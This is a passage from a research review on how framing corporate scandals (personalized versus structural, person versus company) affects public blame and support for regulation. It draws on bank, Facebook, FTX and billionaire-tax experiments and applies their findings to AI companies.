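The blame that Fincorp avoided through the joint venture did not shift to its partners. Average blame across all the companies in the story was 0.73 points lower with the joint venture than when Fincorp acted alone. Knight and Goldstein put that at slightly more than one standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a survey, which is a large effect for a change of a few sentences. Blame was only slightly higher when the tax authorities were investigating Fincorp itself over the joint venture (an average of 4.09) than when they were investigating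 the venture (3.81), and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A fair judgement that a company in a joint venture had less to do with the offence than a company acting alone could explain why people blamed it less, but not why they also thought the tax evasion itself less serious when the same tax had gone unpaid. Knight and Goldstein had not registered a prediction about severity in advance, so that result needs repeating. They also expect complexity to protect companies less when a harm has identifiable victims, because people then have a stronger motive to find someone guilty. Complexity lowered blame only from a very high level to a fairly high one.

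Many AI harms involve several organisations, such as the developer of a model, the company that builds a product on it and the firm that hosts it. If the Fincorp result carries over, each will attract less blame than a single company would have. A famous owner might reverse this. In the Grok scandal, xAI had built the chatbot and X had put it in front of users, but anyone who knew that Elon Musk controlled both could easily have blamed him. Knight and Goldstein didn't name an executive in their article, so we can't tell from it how much blame naming one would restore.

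Their result also suggests a drawback of structural framing. Explaining the Hugging Face breach through rival developers, investors and a slow Congress adds actors to the story, much as the joint venture did. Knight and Goldstein cite research in which people assign less blame when a causal chain is complex or has several possible agents. Readers of a structural story might therefore blame everyone a little less, and even think the breach less serious. This is an inference, because Knight and Goldstein varied who owned what and did not add discussion of competition or law.

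### A person or a company, for the same act

Two lines of research disagree about whether people judge a person or a company more harshly for the same act.

Tyler and Mentovich (2010), in *Punishing Collective Entities*, argue that blame depends on judging character and intentions, which is easier to do with a person than with a company. In their study of only about 35 people on the New York University campus, participants read a newspaper article about either a supervisor or a company that consistently refused to hire women. Those who read about the supervisor agreed more strongly that the behaviour was discriminatory (an average of 2.44, where 1 meant strong agreement) than those who read about the company (3.40). They also wanted a harsher punishment (3.44 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale), although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

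Their larger surveys point in a similar direction, but they measure how strongly people act on a judgement rather than whom they judge worse. Among 4,430 American employees, a low opinion of a supervisor's ethics was linked to acts such as ignoring instructions or undermining the supervisor. This link was more than twice as strong as the one between a low opinion of the company's ethics and acts such as taking supplies or arriving late. The same employees rated their supervisors as very slightly more ethical than their companies, 3.25 against 3.21 out of 5.

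Arthur Jago and Jeffrey Pfeffer found the opposite in six experiments, which Binns (2020) describes in *We're Willing to Excuse Bad People But Not Bad Companies*, an article for Stanford's business school. In one, 825 people from several countries read about ten kinds of misconduct by either a person or an organisation. They rated the organisation as more unethical, whether they lived in Sweden, South Korea or on a US campus. In other experiments, people also thought the organisation had done more harm, even when the harm was identical. Among 506 American adults, nonprofits were judged as harshly as for-profit companies, while family businesses and government agencies were judged less harshly. Pfeffer's explanation is that organisations often have more power, so people see them as having had more choice.

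Both teams compared different culprits, and a company differs from a person in size, money and much else. Tang, Koval and colleagues, in *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members*, removed that problem by describing one culprit in two ways. Some participants read that Keller's Market was a catering company of three caterers who owned and ran it. Others read that three named caterers owned and ran Keller's Market. Participants held the culprit more responsible for a bad outcome (complaints about processed ingredients and a mishandled order) when the description put the company first. They also thought it had more control over what happened, and the more control they saw, the more punishment they wanted.

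| Study | Comparison | Wrong | Participants | Whom people judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler and Mentovich | Supervisor or company | Refusing to hire women | About 35 on a campus | The supervisor |
| Binns, on Jago and Pfeffer | Person or organisation | Ten kinds of misconduct | 825 in several countries | The organisation |
| Tang and colleagues | One firm, described as a company or as its owners | Bad catering | 213 online, in the first of several experiments | The company |

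Tyler and Mentovich knew of earlier evidence against their view from Valerie Hans, who studied juries and found that jurors expect more of a reasonable corporation than of a reasonable person. They replied that her cases mostly concerned negligence, and that people would judge individuals more harshly for wrongs such as lying and stealing, where character matters most. If so, the public would blame OpenAI more than Altman for a badly built sandbox, but would blame Altman more for a lie about it. But Jago and Pfeffer's examples included lying about a rival and failing to pay taxes, and people still judged the organisation more harshly.

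The individual's position is a more likely explanation. Jago and Pfeffer's individuals mostly acted for themselves, for instance by dumping waste, and had only a private person's resources. Tyler and Mentovich's supervisor used his power inside a company against job applicants, so readers had no reason to doubt that he could have acted otherwise. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the description of the firm affected blame less when they made it explicit that the owners controlled the outcome. A result from 35 people and one article could also easily be a fluke, while the evidence that people judge companies more harshly comes from many more people and a wider range of misconduct.

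This suggests that "Meta" will usually attract more blame than "Mark Zuckerberg" for the same decision, but that the gap will narrow when a story explains that Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Pfeffer, who used Zuckerberg as an example, thinks people see him as small beside the company he runs, and hence as "fallible and forgivable". He advised companies in trouble to attribute the harm to particular employees, because they would probably attract less blame than the company. Tyler and Mentovich also recommended naming the people behind decisions, but so that the public could judge them properly. They added that people give more freedom to depart from the rules to a person who seems well-meaning than to an organisation. An AI executive with a reputation for caring about safety might benefit from this.

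None of these experiments used a famous executive, and party loyalties can affect whom people blame, as they did after the collapse of FTX.

### Bad apples or company culture

A story can also name people and still blame the organisation that produced them. *From Absolution to Action* (Guckian, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults about corporate scandals that broke between 2015 and 2017. People who attributed such scandals to a company's culture rather than to "a few bad apples" were more aware of the scandals, more concerned about them and more likely to have taken action against the companies.

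This counts against the idea that people need an individual villain before they will act. But the researchers measured beliefs without changing them, so the cause could run the other way. Someone who follows one scandal after another may conclude that a few bad individuals can't explain them all. People who blame corporate culture also aren't giving a fully structural explanation, since they blame the company and not the system.

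People who blame an individual don't all blame the same one. Columbia Business School's *Who is to blame?* (2010) describes Michael Morris's comparison of American and Japanese media coverage of corporate scandals. Americans tended to blame the individuals most closely linked to the event, while the Japanese public held the organisation's leader or figurehead responsible. If these patterns held for the Hugging Face breach, Americans would tend to blame whoever designed the sandbox, and the Japanese public would blame Altman.

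Research on company performance gives a more general reason to expect leaders to attract attention. In "The Romance of Leadership" (1985), the management scholars James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argued that people overestimate how much leaders determine a company's success. They compared interest in leadership, for instance in the business press, with the performance of companies, industries and the economy. In their experiments, people who read about a company's results and explained them gave the leader's part more weight when the results were very good or very bad than when they were middling.

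A catastrophe at an AI company would be an extreme result, so many people might attribute it to the chief executive even after reading a story entirely about competition and weak laws. That would shrink the difference between the two framings' effects. But Meindl and his colleagues studied explanations of business success and failure, and people can think a leader caused something without thinking the leader did wrong. A reader could attribute everything OpenAI does to Altman and still, as Pfeffer would expect, forgive him more readily than they would forgive the company.

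## Do stories of corporate wrongdoing raise support for regulation, and do structural versions do more?

Blame matters for regulation mainly if it changes which rules people want. Pepper Culpepper and several co-authors ran some of the largest experiments on whether it does, using stories about banks and Facebook. Their bank experiment compared a story about a system with a story about one person, but that person was a victim of the bank, not its chief executive.

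### Five versions of a bank scandal

For *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in three waves during 2020. The first wave recorded the background and opinions of 27,673 people. The researchers randomly gave each of the 17,474 who returned for the second wave one of eight short news articles, then asked them about regulating banks.

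Five of the articles covered a real scandal at a large bank, in language adapted from the press. Americans read about Wells Fargo and Germans about Deutsche Bank. *How news coverage affects views of bank regulation after financial scandals*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes some of these scandals, including the millions of accounts that Wells Fargo opened without customers' approval and a rogue trader's losses of billions of euros at Société Générale. A control group read about the ordinary business of a company outside banking, such as Office Depot. The remaining two articles were a neutral description of banks' earnings and strategies and a piece praising a bank and its chief executive.

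Within each country the scandal stories all dealt with the same bank, but four of them added something to the plain account.

| Story | What it added to the plain account | Rise in support for regulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scandal | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Left party | The views of a major left-wing party | 0.10 |
| Right party | The views of a major right-wing party | 0.13 |
| Regulatory capture | The banks' influence over regulators and government | 0.12 |
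| Victim | The experience of one person the bank had harmed | 0.11 |

The rises are relative to the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5 where a higher score means more support for strict rules. The score combines answers on how far people agreed with six statements. One was that bank executives should face jail if they take excessive risks that endanger jobs and the economy. The others concerned bonuses, tax loopholes, the power to punish banks that exploit consumers, the danger that heavy regulation would reduce lending, and former officials who go to work for banks they used to regulate.

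All five stories raised the score by a modest 13% to 17% of a standard deviation, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. For comparison, people who trusted banks one point less on a nine-point scale scored 0.16 points higher. The article praising a chief executive made no significant difference, so flattering coverage of a leader does not seem to weaken support for regulation much, at least for banks.

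Regulatory capture means that an industry has gained control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The capture story is structural because it explains the scandal by close ties between banks and government, such as people moving between senior jobs in both. The victim story is episodic in Iyengar's sense. Taeku Lee, one of the researchers, had expected the victim story to do much better than a plain one. In a podcast interview, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), he said he based this hunch on framing research and his earlier work as an organizer, and he imagined that many campaigners share it.

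The story of a bank's victim raised support for government action about as much as the other stories did, although Iyengar's experiment on unemployment had suggested otherwise. The difference may be that a bank's victim has an obvious wrongdoer to blame, which an unemployed person in a news report often lacks.

The capture story kept the bank as the wrongdoer and added compliant officials, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a structural cause to a story with a culprit, not of replacing the culprit. None of the eight articles described competition pushing every bank to take the same risks, which would be closer to the usual structural account of AI. Extra culprits diluted blame in the Fincorp experiment, but adding officials to the bank story did not reduce support for regulation, perhaps because people who are unsure whom to blame still want rules. An experiment would need to measure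 both blame and support to test that explanation.

### How large a difference could the bank experiment have missed?

Two stories may have similar measured effects because they work equally well or because the experiment was too small to separate them. The second wave had eight groups of about 2,180 people each. Even if two stories were equally effective, the averages of their groups would typically differ by √(2/2,180), or about 0.030 SD, because the groups contain different people.

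Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which requires the difference to be about 2.8 times the typical random one (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Here, that is 0.085 SD, or about 0.065 points on the five-point scale. The total effect of reading a scandal story was only 0.13 to 0.17 SD, so the experiment would probably have failed to detect a difference even if one framing had been a third more effective than another.

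The same formula gives the number of readers that each story would need.

| Difference between two stories | Gap in points | Readers needed per story |
|---|---|---|
| One is twice as effective as the other | 0.11 | about 770 |
| One is half again as effective as the other | 0.055 | about 3,100 |
| Right party against plain scandal, as observed | 0.03 | about 10,300 |
| Capture against victim, as observed | 0.01 | about 93,000 |

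The capture story had a larger effect than the victim story by 0.01 points, plus or minus about 0.05. The true capture effect could be anywhere from a third smaller than the victim effect to 50% larger, but it is very unlikely to be twice as large. These figures are approximate because the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population, which usually widens the margins a little.

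Culpepper and colleagues did not design the experiment to rank the stories. They based their advance check of group sizes on the effect of a story against the control, which they assumed would be about a third of a standard deviation, at least twice what they found. Still, whether people read about the scandal at all mattered considerably more than which of the five versions they read, which is useful to anyone choosing how to tell such a story.

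### Is the capture story more consistent?

An earlier abstract of the study, Culpepper (2021), reported that stories connecting scandals to political capture changed preferences "the most consistently", meaning in more countries than the other stories did. The published abstract omits this claim, but the finding was the researchers' reason for using a capture story again in the third wave.

This is weak evidence that structural framing works better. Each story had only about 365 readers per country. If every story had the same true effect of 0.15 SD, a group of that size would produce a statistically significant result only a little more than half the time. Each of the five stories would then reach significance in some countries and not in others largely by chance, and one would look the most consistent.

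In the third wave, from August to October 2020, the researchers wrote new capture stories about other banks, such as Goldman Sachs in the United States and Wirecard in Germany. Across the six countries, the stories raised support for regulation by 0.06 points, half the earlier effect. They raised support in Australia, France and the United Kingdom but made no significant difference in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. The researchers attribute the American result to the "fevered electoral climate" of September 2020 and the German one to the story they used there. Some shrinkage would also be expected if luck had partly inflated the capture story's earlier result. The researchers did not test the other four versions again, so we can't tell whether their effects would have shrunk as much.

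### Did people want punishment or rules?

The bank experiment is a poor test of whether stories shift support from rules to punishment, because its six-item scale combines the two. Jail for executives targets individuals, while most of the other items concern what banks may do or what the government may do to them.

The equal scores don't show whether the stories led people to support the same remedies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim story raised agreement with jail by 0.36 points and agreement with each of the other five statements by 0.06. If all six items counted equally, the average rise would be 0.11. A capture story that raised agreement with every statement by 0.11 would have the same average, even though the victim story raised support for jail far more than for any other remedy.

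The results count against a strong version of the worry. Each story was about one bank, but on average people responded by wanting stricter rules for banks in general, rather than treating the scandal as one bad bank's problem. However, no rival bank appeared in the stories claiming to have behaved well. When Grossmann interviewed Lee and asked about that defence, Lee conceded that powerful companies probably can separate themselves from an offender.

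### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a Facebook app to obtain private information on as many as 87 million people, which could help it target voters. In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) tested how reading about the scandal affected 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In March 2023 they asked participants for their opinions on regulating technology companies. Ten days later they invited the same people back and randomly assigned them to read an article about either the scandal or an ordinary retail company.

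They measured support for regulation with four statements, again on a five-point scale. The first was that the government should increase its regulation of companies "such as Amazon, Facebook and Google". The others were that it should stop technology companies from profiting from private information, stop them from spreading false or harmful content even if that limited free expression somewhat, and regulate them even if that meant fewer inventions like the iPhone.

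The article raised support in all four countries, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The only statistically significant difference between countries was the one between these two. The researchers had predicted no effect in the United States, because the big technology companies have their headquarters there, but the effect was largest there. One possible reason is that Americans wanted less regulation than the British to begin with, so their support had more room to rise.

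The share of readers who strongly supported regulation rose after the article from 36% to 50% among people in the political centre and on the right, and from 53% to 63% among progressives. The left and the right did not react significantly differently in any country. These percentages compare readers' answers before and after the article, so part of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice. Strong support also meant an average answer above 4, so someone who moved from 3.9 to 4.1 would count as a new strong supporter despite changing their mind very little.

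The article raised issue salience more than it raised support, as Culpepper's account of scandals predicts. Readers rated the regulation of technology companies 0.44 points more important to them personally than the control group did, and 0.55 points more in the United States and France. For the bank experiment, *Banklash* reports only the stories' effects on support for rules, not on salience, so the victim story and the capture story could have differed in how much they made people care.

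The Facebook experiment can't separate the effects of personalized and structural framing, because the researchers wrote only one scandal article for each country and did not compare a version about Mark Zuckerberg with one about the company or weak privacy law. The article also reported that Facebook had escaped legal liability, a structural detail that the researchers acknowledge may have influenced readers separately. A story about a culprit whom the law failed to punish is close to the combination that some expect to work best, but showing that the combination helped would require a version without the liability detail.

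All four statements in the technology scale concern rules for companies, so the experiment shows that a scandal at one company can raise support for structural regulation, including of companies that weren't involved. The survey didn't measure whether people who read the article also wanted Zuckerberg fined or removed.

### What anger does

Reading about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica raised anger by 1.58 points, much more than it changed opinion. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the article's effect on support for regulation passed through anger. They multiplied the increase in anger by the difference in support associated with each additional point of anger, which gives 1.58 × 0.144, or about 0.23 points. They concluded that anger accounts for more than 99% of the article's total effect on support, salience and intention to take political action.

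That figure is probably too high. For salience, the same multiplication gives 1.58 × 0.194, or about 0.31 points, closer to 70% of the 0.44-point rise. The researchers also could randomize who read the article but not who became angry. A reader who learned something shocking might become both angrier and more convinced that the law needed changing, without the anger itself changing any opinion. Anger is still a plausible mechanism, and CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, the project's report to its European Union funder, says that the bank stories also had their effect through anger.

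If stories raise support for regulation mainly by making people angry, personalized framing should have an advantage, since Culpepper thinks people find it hard to be angry at a system. But the capture story did about as well as the others. Perhaps a story about cosy relations between bankers and officials makes people angry at the system by showing them recognizable people within it. A story about AI companies that hire their former regulators might work the same way. A story about race dynamics offers fewer people to be angry at, so it could worry readers without making them angry.

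In a separate experiment, the project's researchers tested a "rigged economy" account of inequality, taken from an article by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. According to CORDIS, stories about where inequality comes from changed people's views on redistribution, while simple facts about the level of inequality did not. This supports using structural stories over statistics, though it doesn't show that they work better than stories about people.

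### Where scandal stories fail

Switzerland was the only country where the bank stories had no significant effect in either wave. Swiss respondents trusted big banks more than people elsewhere did, averaging 4.0 on the nine-point scale compared with 2.9 in Germany. The researchers suggest that the Swiss had less resentment for a scandal to bring out.

In one experiment, people read that Exxon's own scientists had accurately modelled global warming since the late 1970s while the company stressed the uncertainty. Readers in Britain, France and Germany then wanted more climate regulation and cared more about the issue. Among Americans, only Democrats wanted more regulation, and neither party's supporters cared more. Culpepper gave Grossmann a similar explanation for the weak American response. He thinks Americans are less angry at fossil fuel companies than Europeans are, and that climate change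 has become an easy issue in the United States, meaning people already know what their side thinks.

The Facebook experiment conflicts with the explanation based on existing resentment. Readers who were already angry at technology companies moved by only about 0.13 points after reading the article, while those who were not angry moved by about 0.32. The angry readers may have had less room to move because they already wanted strict rules, but if the effect depended on prior anger, the calmer readers should not have moved more. The difference between hard and easy issues better explains the Exxon result, because it accounts for why only Republicans did not move. On this explanation, scandals at AI companies will raise support for regulation across party lines only until the parties take fixed sides. Even on a hard issue, a culprit with strong party ties can divide opinion, as happened after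 the collapse of FTX.

The researchers also examined whether scandal stories work by teaching people something new or by reminding them of what they already dislike. Evidence from the bank experiment leaned towards learning. In the Facebook experiment, readers who neither disliked technology companies beforehand nor learned anything new did not change their views. If the stories work by teaching, a little-known fact about how AI companies operate may raise support for regulation more than another story about an executive whose faults are already well known.

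### How long the effects last

In both experiments, people answered the questions soon after reading. Congress takes far longer to pass a law, so the duration of the effects matters as much as their size. Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed the same people in several waves partly to study duration, but they left that question out of *Banklash*.

The best evidence comes from studies of other topics. *Watching the News Over … and Over Again* (Communication Currents, 2015), by Sophie Lecheler and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a representative sample of Dutch people read either a positive or a negative news article on the care of the elderly. Some read one article, and others read three more like it over the next two weeks. A single article still influenced opinion after two weeks but not after six, while repeated articles still had an effect at six weeks. Repetition strengthened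 the effect only when the news was negative, and it most affected people with a moderate knowledge of politics.

Other framing research has found similar results. *Getting real* (2011), an experiment with 625 people, found that framing effects were surprisingly persistent over two weeks. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review, found that most studies report effects that outlast the first exposure, but that their duration depends heavily on whether people also encounter competing frames. It also found that little is known about how long emotional responses last, an important gap if scandal stories work mainly through anger.

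Unlike a single article, a real scandal reaches people many times. In the Dutch experiment, repetition helped when the news was negative, as it is in a scandal. But the company will offer its own account, and its rivals and political allies may offer others. If an executive blamed in a story replies that competition left no choice, that competing frame could shorten the story's effect. New scandals can later revive attention. CORDIS reports that from 2012 onwards press coverage of bank regulation rose and fell with coverage of bank scandals.

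### From opinion to pressure

Neither experiment measured what legislators do. California and the European Union adopted strict rules for technology companies after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but an experiment on readers can't show how much public opinion contributed. The closest measure of political pressure is whether people said they would take actions in the coming year such as signing a petition, joining a protest or contacting their representative about technology companies. The Facebook article significantly raised these intentions in Germany and the United States but not in France or the United Kingdom.

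The people who came to care more about the issue after reading the article were also more likely to plan some action. Many of them had started with little intention of doing anything and with less trust in government than other readers. Culpepper and colleagues see this as a sign that scandals can activate people who normally ignore politics. Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, because people whose first answers happened to be unusually low tend to give higher ones the second time. Intentions are also a weak guide to action, since far more people say they will write to a legislator than ever do.

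Lee told Grossmann that if researchers pooled every scandal, they would probably find little visible effect on regulation, and that the effect might not even be very positive. He and Culpepper focus on the exceptional scandals that did lead to change, to learn what made that change possible.

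## What changes when the story is about one well-known person?

In the bank and Facebook experiments, readers could blame a company whose politics few of them had thought about. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Americans could blame its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was already famous and was the second-largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in that year's elections, after George Soros. Investors valued FTX at more than $32 billion at its peak. It went bankrupt with more than a million creditors and debts of up to $8 billion, after Bankman-Fried secretly moved customers' money into his own trading firm.

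### One fraud, two explanations

Pepper Culpepper, Taeku Lee and their colleagues had already surveyed people's political attitudes in six countries, and their research assistants were monitoring the news, Twitter and Google searches for a corporate scandal that the public was noticing. Eleven days after the bankruptcy, the team began questioning 2,036 Americans it had already surveyed, and in March 2023 it questioned 1,679 of them again.

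The researchers asked respondents which of five events had recently been in the news, and treated the 66% who picked FTX as aware of the scandal. These people's support for regulating cryptocurrency averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.68 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Democrats who knew about FTX scored about 0.19 points higher than Democrats who didn't, while Republicans who knew about it scored about 0.21 points lower than Republicans who didn't. The researchers conclude that Republicans were unmoved, which understates the difference they estimated.

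People who had heard of FTX had higher incomes, followed the news more closely and knew more about politics. The researchers adjusted for these differences, and found the same pattern when they compared matched groups. But they wrote their questions about cryptocurrency only after the collapse, so they couldn't check what respondents had thought before it. Republicans who follow financial news may have disliked crypto regulation all along.

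In March 2023 the researchers offered four possible causes of the scandal and let people choose as many as they liked. The two most popular were the moral failings of FTX's executives (a personalized explanation) and a lack of regulation (a structural one).

| Group | Blamed executives' moral failings | Blamed a lack of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 18% | 31% |
| Republicans | 41% | 14% |
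| Right-wing people who heard about FTX from a left-leaning source | 35% | 26% |
| Right-wing people who heard from a right-leaning source | 59% | 12% |
| Right-wing people who heard some other way | 54% | 10% |

Polls after the collapse found that 70% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans thought a court should convict Bankman-Fried, but they were hearing different accounts of why the fraud had happened. The researchers counted words about morality and regulation in two months of FTX coverage. Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* were far more likely to discuss morality, and right-leaning outlets often mentioned Bankman-Fried's donations to Democrats. The *New York Times* and MSNBC mentioned regulation much more often. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book, notes that 42% of Democrats who first heard about FTX from a left-leaning source blamed weak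 regulation, well above the figure for Democrats in general.

Among right-wing people, the 14-point difference between those who get their news from left-leaning sources and those who get it from right-leaning sources is nearly as large as the 17-point gap between the parties. So people may have learned from the news which explanation to believe. But conservatives who read the *New York Times* may already have been more open to regulation.

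These results fit the prediction that personalized explanations make people less likely to want new rules, since someone who blames a fraud on one man's greed has little reason to change the law. But they don't show that the explanation caused the lack of interest in regulation, because Republicans usually want less regulation anyway, and some may have chosen the cause that suited this preference. The study had too few participants to test whether Republicans who blamed weak regulation also wanted more regulation.

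### The same article for everyone

The team then ran an experiment in which everyone in the treatment group read the same account. They recorded the opinions of a new sample of Americans and, 11 days later, randomly assigned each person an article about either FTX or the office-supplies retailer Office Depot. Both steps were completed by 968 people. The FTX article combined material from the *New York Times*, the *New York Post* and CNN, and carried no logo so that readers could not dismiss it based on its source.

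The story about one well-known person raised support for crypto regulation by 0.11 points, or 13% of a standard deviation, about as much as the scandal stories in *Banklash* did. This time, support rose by 0.23 points among Republicans and did not change among Democrats.

The researchers had not predicted this party difference. They suggest that the article explained to Republicans how unclear rules had made the fraud easier, which their usual news sources had played down. A simpler possibility is that Democrats' scores had less room to rise, since they began at 4.18 out of 5 and Republicans' at 3.78. The pattern was the same among people who hadn't heard of FTX before, which counts against the idea that earlier news had already persuaded the Democrats. They may still have wanted strict rules beforehand. The party difference also comes from an unplanned comparison of fairly small groups,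 so the result needs to be replicated.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either framing, because the article contained both. It described the back door that Bankman-Fried had ordered his staff to build so he could take clients' money, and it explained how unclear regulation had created the conditions for this. The structural explanation may have persuaded Republicans, but they may equally have been angry at a Democratic donor, or both may have contributed. Separating these effects would have required one version of the article with only the back door and another with only the unclear regulation.

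### What Congress did about crypto

Punishment came fairly quickly. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022, the evening before he was due to testify to a House committee. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors relied on existing law, which weakened the argument that the scandal had exposed a gap in the law.

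Before the collapse, senators from both parties had already proposed new rules. Their bill, the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act of August 2022, would have put a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, in charge of crypto exchanges. But Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it, and after the collapse his support became an embarrassment. The bill died without a vote. The four predictions leave out the risk that a disgraced executive can discredit the rules he asked for. This risk could matter for AI, where several chief executives have publicly called for regulation.

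In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It regulates stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, so it doesn't deal with exchanges like FTX. The same month, the House passed the CLARITY Act, which would require crypto exchanges to keep customers' money separate from their own. That comes much closer to addressing what went wrong at FTX, but the vote was two years and eight months after the exchange collapsed. The crypto industry, which had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, wanted both bills, so its lobbying probably explains their progress better than anger at Bankman-Fried does.

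The GENIUS Act still contains rules aimed at individuals. An issuer's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its monthly report on reserves and can go to prison for knowingly signing a false one. The law also bars people convicted of felonies such as embezzlement and financial fraud from serving as officers or directors of an issuer. An industry can evidently accept such rules as part of a law it wants.

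Culpepper told Grossmann that voters will get regulation after another big crypto scandal only if left and right come to share a view of it. The GENIUS Act passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 without such a shared view, so a law doesn't require one, at least when the industry is in favour.

### Five billionaires and a tax rate

Most well-known executives are not in the middle of a scandal like FTX. *Billionaire Superstar* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2024) tested whether a billionaire's public image affects support for taxing the rich. The study randomly assigned each of 9,013 Americans to one of five men: Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Michael Bloomberg. Some participants read a piece of information, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then chose the tax rate they would set on personal income above $10 million. The control group's average was 42.5%, compared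 with a top federal rate of 37%.

Some people saw a picture and description of a lavish home, such as Gates's $130 million mansion in Washington state. Others read evidence that the man had not earned his fortune simply through honest hard work. For Bezos this was an interview in which he credited luck, and for Gates an article claiming that he had stolen the idea for Microsoft. A third message compared earnings, and people assigned to Musk read that he had made about $1.85 million an hour on average since 2012. A fourth compared the average tax rate of the 25 richest Americans, 16%, with the 21% paid by a typical American. Some of its readers also learned about two ways of avoiding tax, borrowing against shares and setting up companies in tax havens.

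| What people learned | Preferred top tax rate (points) | Support for specific tax measures (SD) | Negative reactions in a separate survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The billionaire's luxury home | +2.0 | +0.08 | 66% |
| Luck or alleged cheating behind the fortune | −0.1 | +0.02 | 53% |
| The billionaire's earnings | +1.9 | +0.02 | 61% |
| Billionaires' low tax rates | −3.9 | −0.11 | 84% |
| Tax loopholes, added to the low tax rates | +0.5 | +0.08 | At least as high as for tax rates |

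In the two middle columns, the effects on the tax rate (half a point or less) and on support for measures (0.02 SD) could be due to chance. The measures included a minimum tax on the wealthiest households and more money for tax enforcement. The support score also counted real donations and a real petition.

The evidence about luck and cheating made people think worse of the billionaire, by 0.14 SD on an index of admiration, trust and similar feelings, but they did not want to tax him more. Information about the luxury home barely changed their feelings about him but still raised support for taxes. So changing what people think of a famous man doesn't guarantee a change in the policy they want, or vice versa. Perez-Truglia and Yusof suggest that people see real fortunes as a mixture of skill, effort, luck and sometimes cheating, and are reluctant to tax them more as long as merit played some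 part.

Learning about billionaires' low tax rates made people more convinced that those taxes were unfairly low, but it also led them to choose lower rates. Perez-Truglia and Yusof attribute this to people's reluctance to move far from the status quo. For example, someone who thinks billionaires pay 30% might want them to pay 40%. If she learns that they pay 20%, a 40% rate would double their tax, so she may settle for 30%. The share of people who signed the petition also fell by 4.9 percentage points, so the effect was not just an artifact of the slider people used to choose a rate.

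The tax message, the one that lowered support, also provoked the most negative reactions. This counts against the idea that stories raise support for regulation mainly by making people angry, although the emotion figures come from a separate survey of 300 people that grouped anger with other unpleasant feelings. Messages about AI could conceivably lower support in a similar way. Telling people how little the law currently requires of AI companies might make a strict law seem like a bigger change, but nobody seems to have tested that.

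Explaining the loopholes raised support for reform by 0.08 SD relative to people who had read only about the low rates. This offset most of the 0.11 SD drop caused by reading about the low rates, so the two messages together left support about where it was among people who read nothing (−0.11 + 0.08 = −0.03). As one would hope from a structural explanation, it also directed people towards measures that would close the gaps, especially the minimum tax and an international tax on large companies.

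Perez-Truglia and Yusof also asked 81 academics, most of whom had done research on redistribution, to predict the results. On average, they expected each message to raise the preferred tax rate by about 5 to 10 points. They predicted 6.8 points for the luxury home, more than three times the real effect. This error and Lee's wrong guess about victims' stories are reasons to distrust anyone's confident predictions about which story will work.

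About a month later, the effects were on average half their original size, and the effect of the earnings message on tax rates had disappeared. The experiment had no version about an unnamed billionaire, so it can't show how much naming someone adds. Participants leaned left, with 50% identifying as Democrats and 18% as Republicans. Reactions did not differ significantly by party, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

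### Exxon and an issue with fixed sides

FTX had a partisan culprit in a field that most people found obscure. Culpepper told Grossmann that more than 70% of those surveyed said they didn't know much about cryptocurrency, and that a quiz confirmed it. In the ExxonKnew scandal, by contrast, the culprit was a company with no famous executive at the centre, and the issue was climate change. As the previous section described, reading about Exxon's deception increased support for climate regulation in Europe and among American Democrats, but not among Republicans.

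In a 2023 survey of 36,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Americans' opinions about climate change were not unusual, but according to Prospect, Americans were unusually sure that they understood the issue well enough to have an opinion. People who feel they already know the answer learn less from a revelation.

An earlier YouGov poll found that the effect on blame did not lead most Republicans to support holding companies accountable. VICE News' *Even Republicans Can Be Convinced That Big Oil's to Blame* reported that learning that oil and gas companies had known about climate change since 1977 made even conservatives more likely to blame them. But most Republicans who were told that the companies had knowingly misled the public still thought neither the public nor the government should hold them accountable, according to e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel messaging has won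 over Republican voters, poll reveals*.

Culpepper told Grossmann that Republicans and Democrats in the United States held very similar views on climate change in the early 1990s and that the partisan division followed conflict among political leaders. By 2015, when the Exxon story broke, climate change was the most polarized issue in the country. AI could become polarized in the same way.

### Politicians and outspoken chief executives

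A chief executive's politics can also affect regulation without changing public opinion, because elected officials react to the executive directly. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023) reports two experiments, run in spring 2023, on 514 elected local politicians across the United States.

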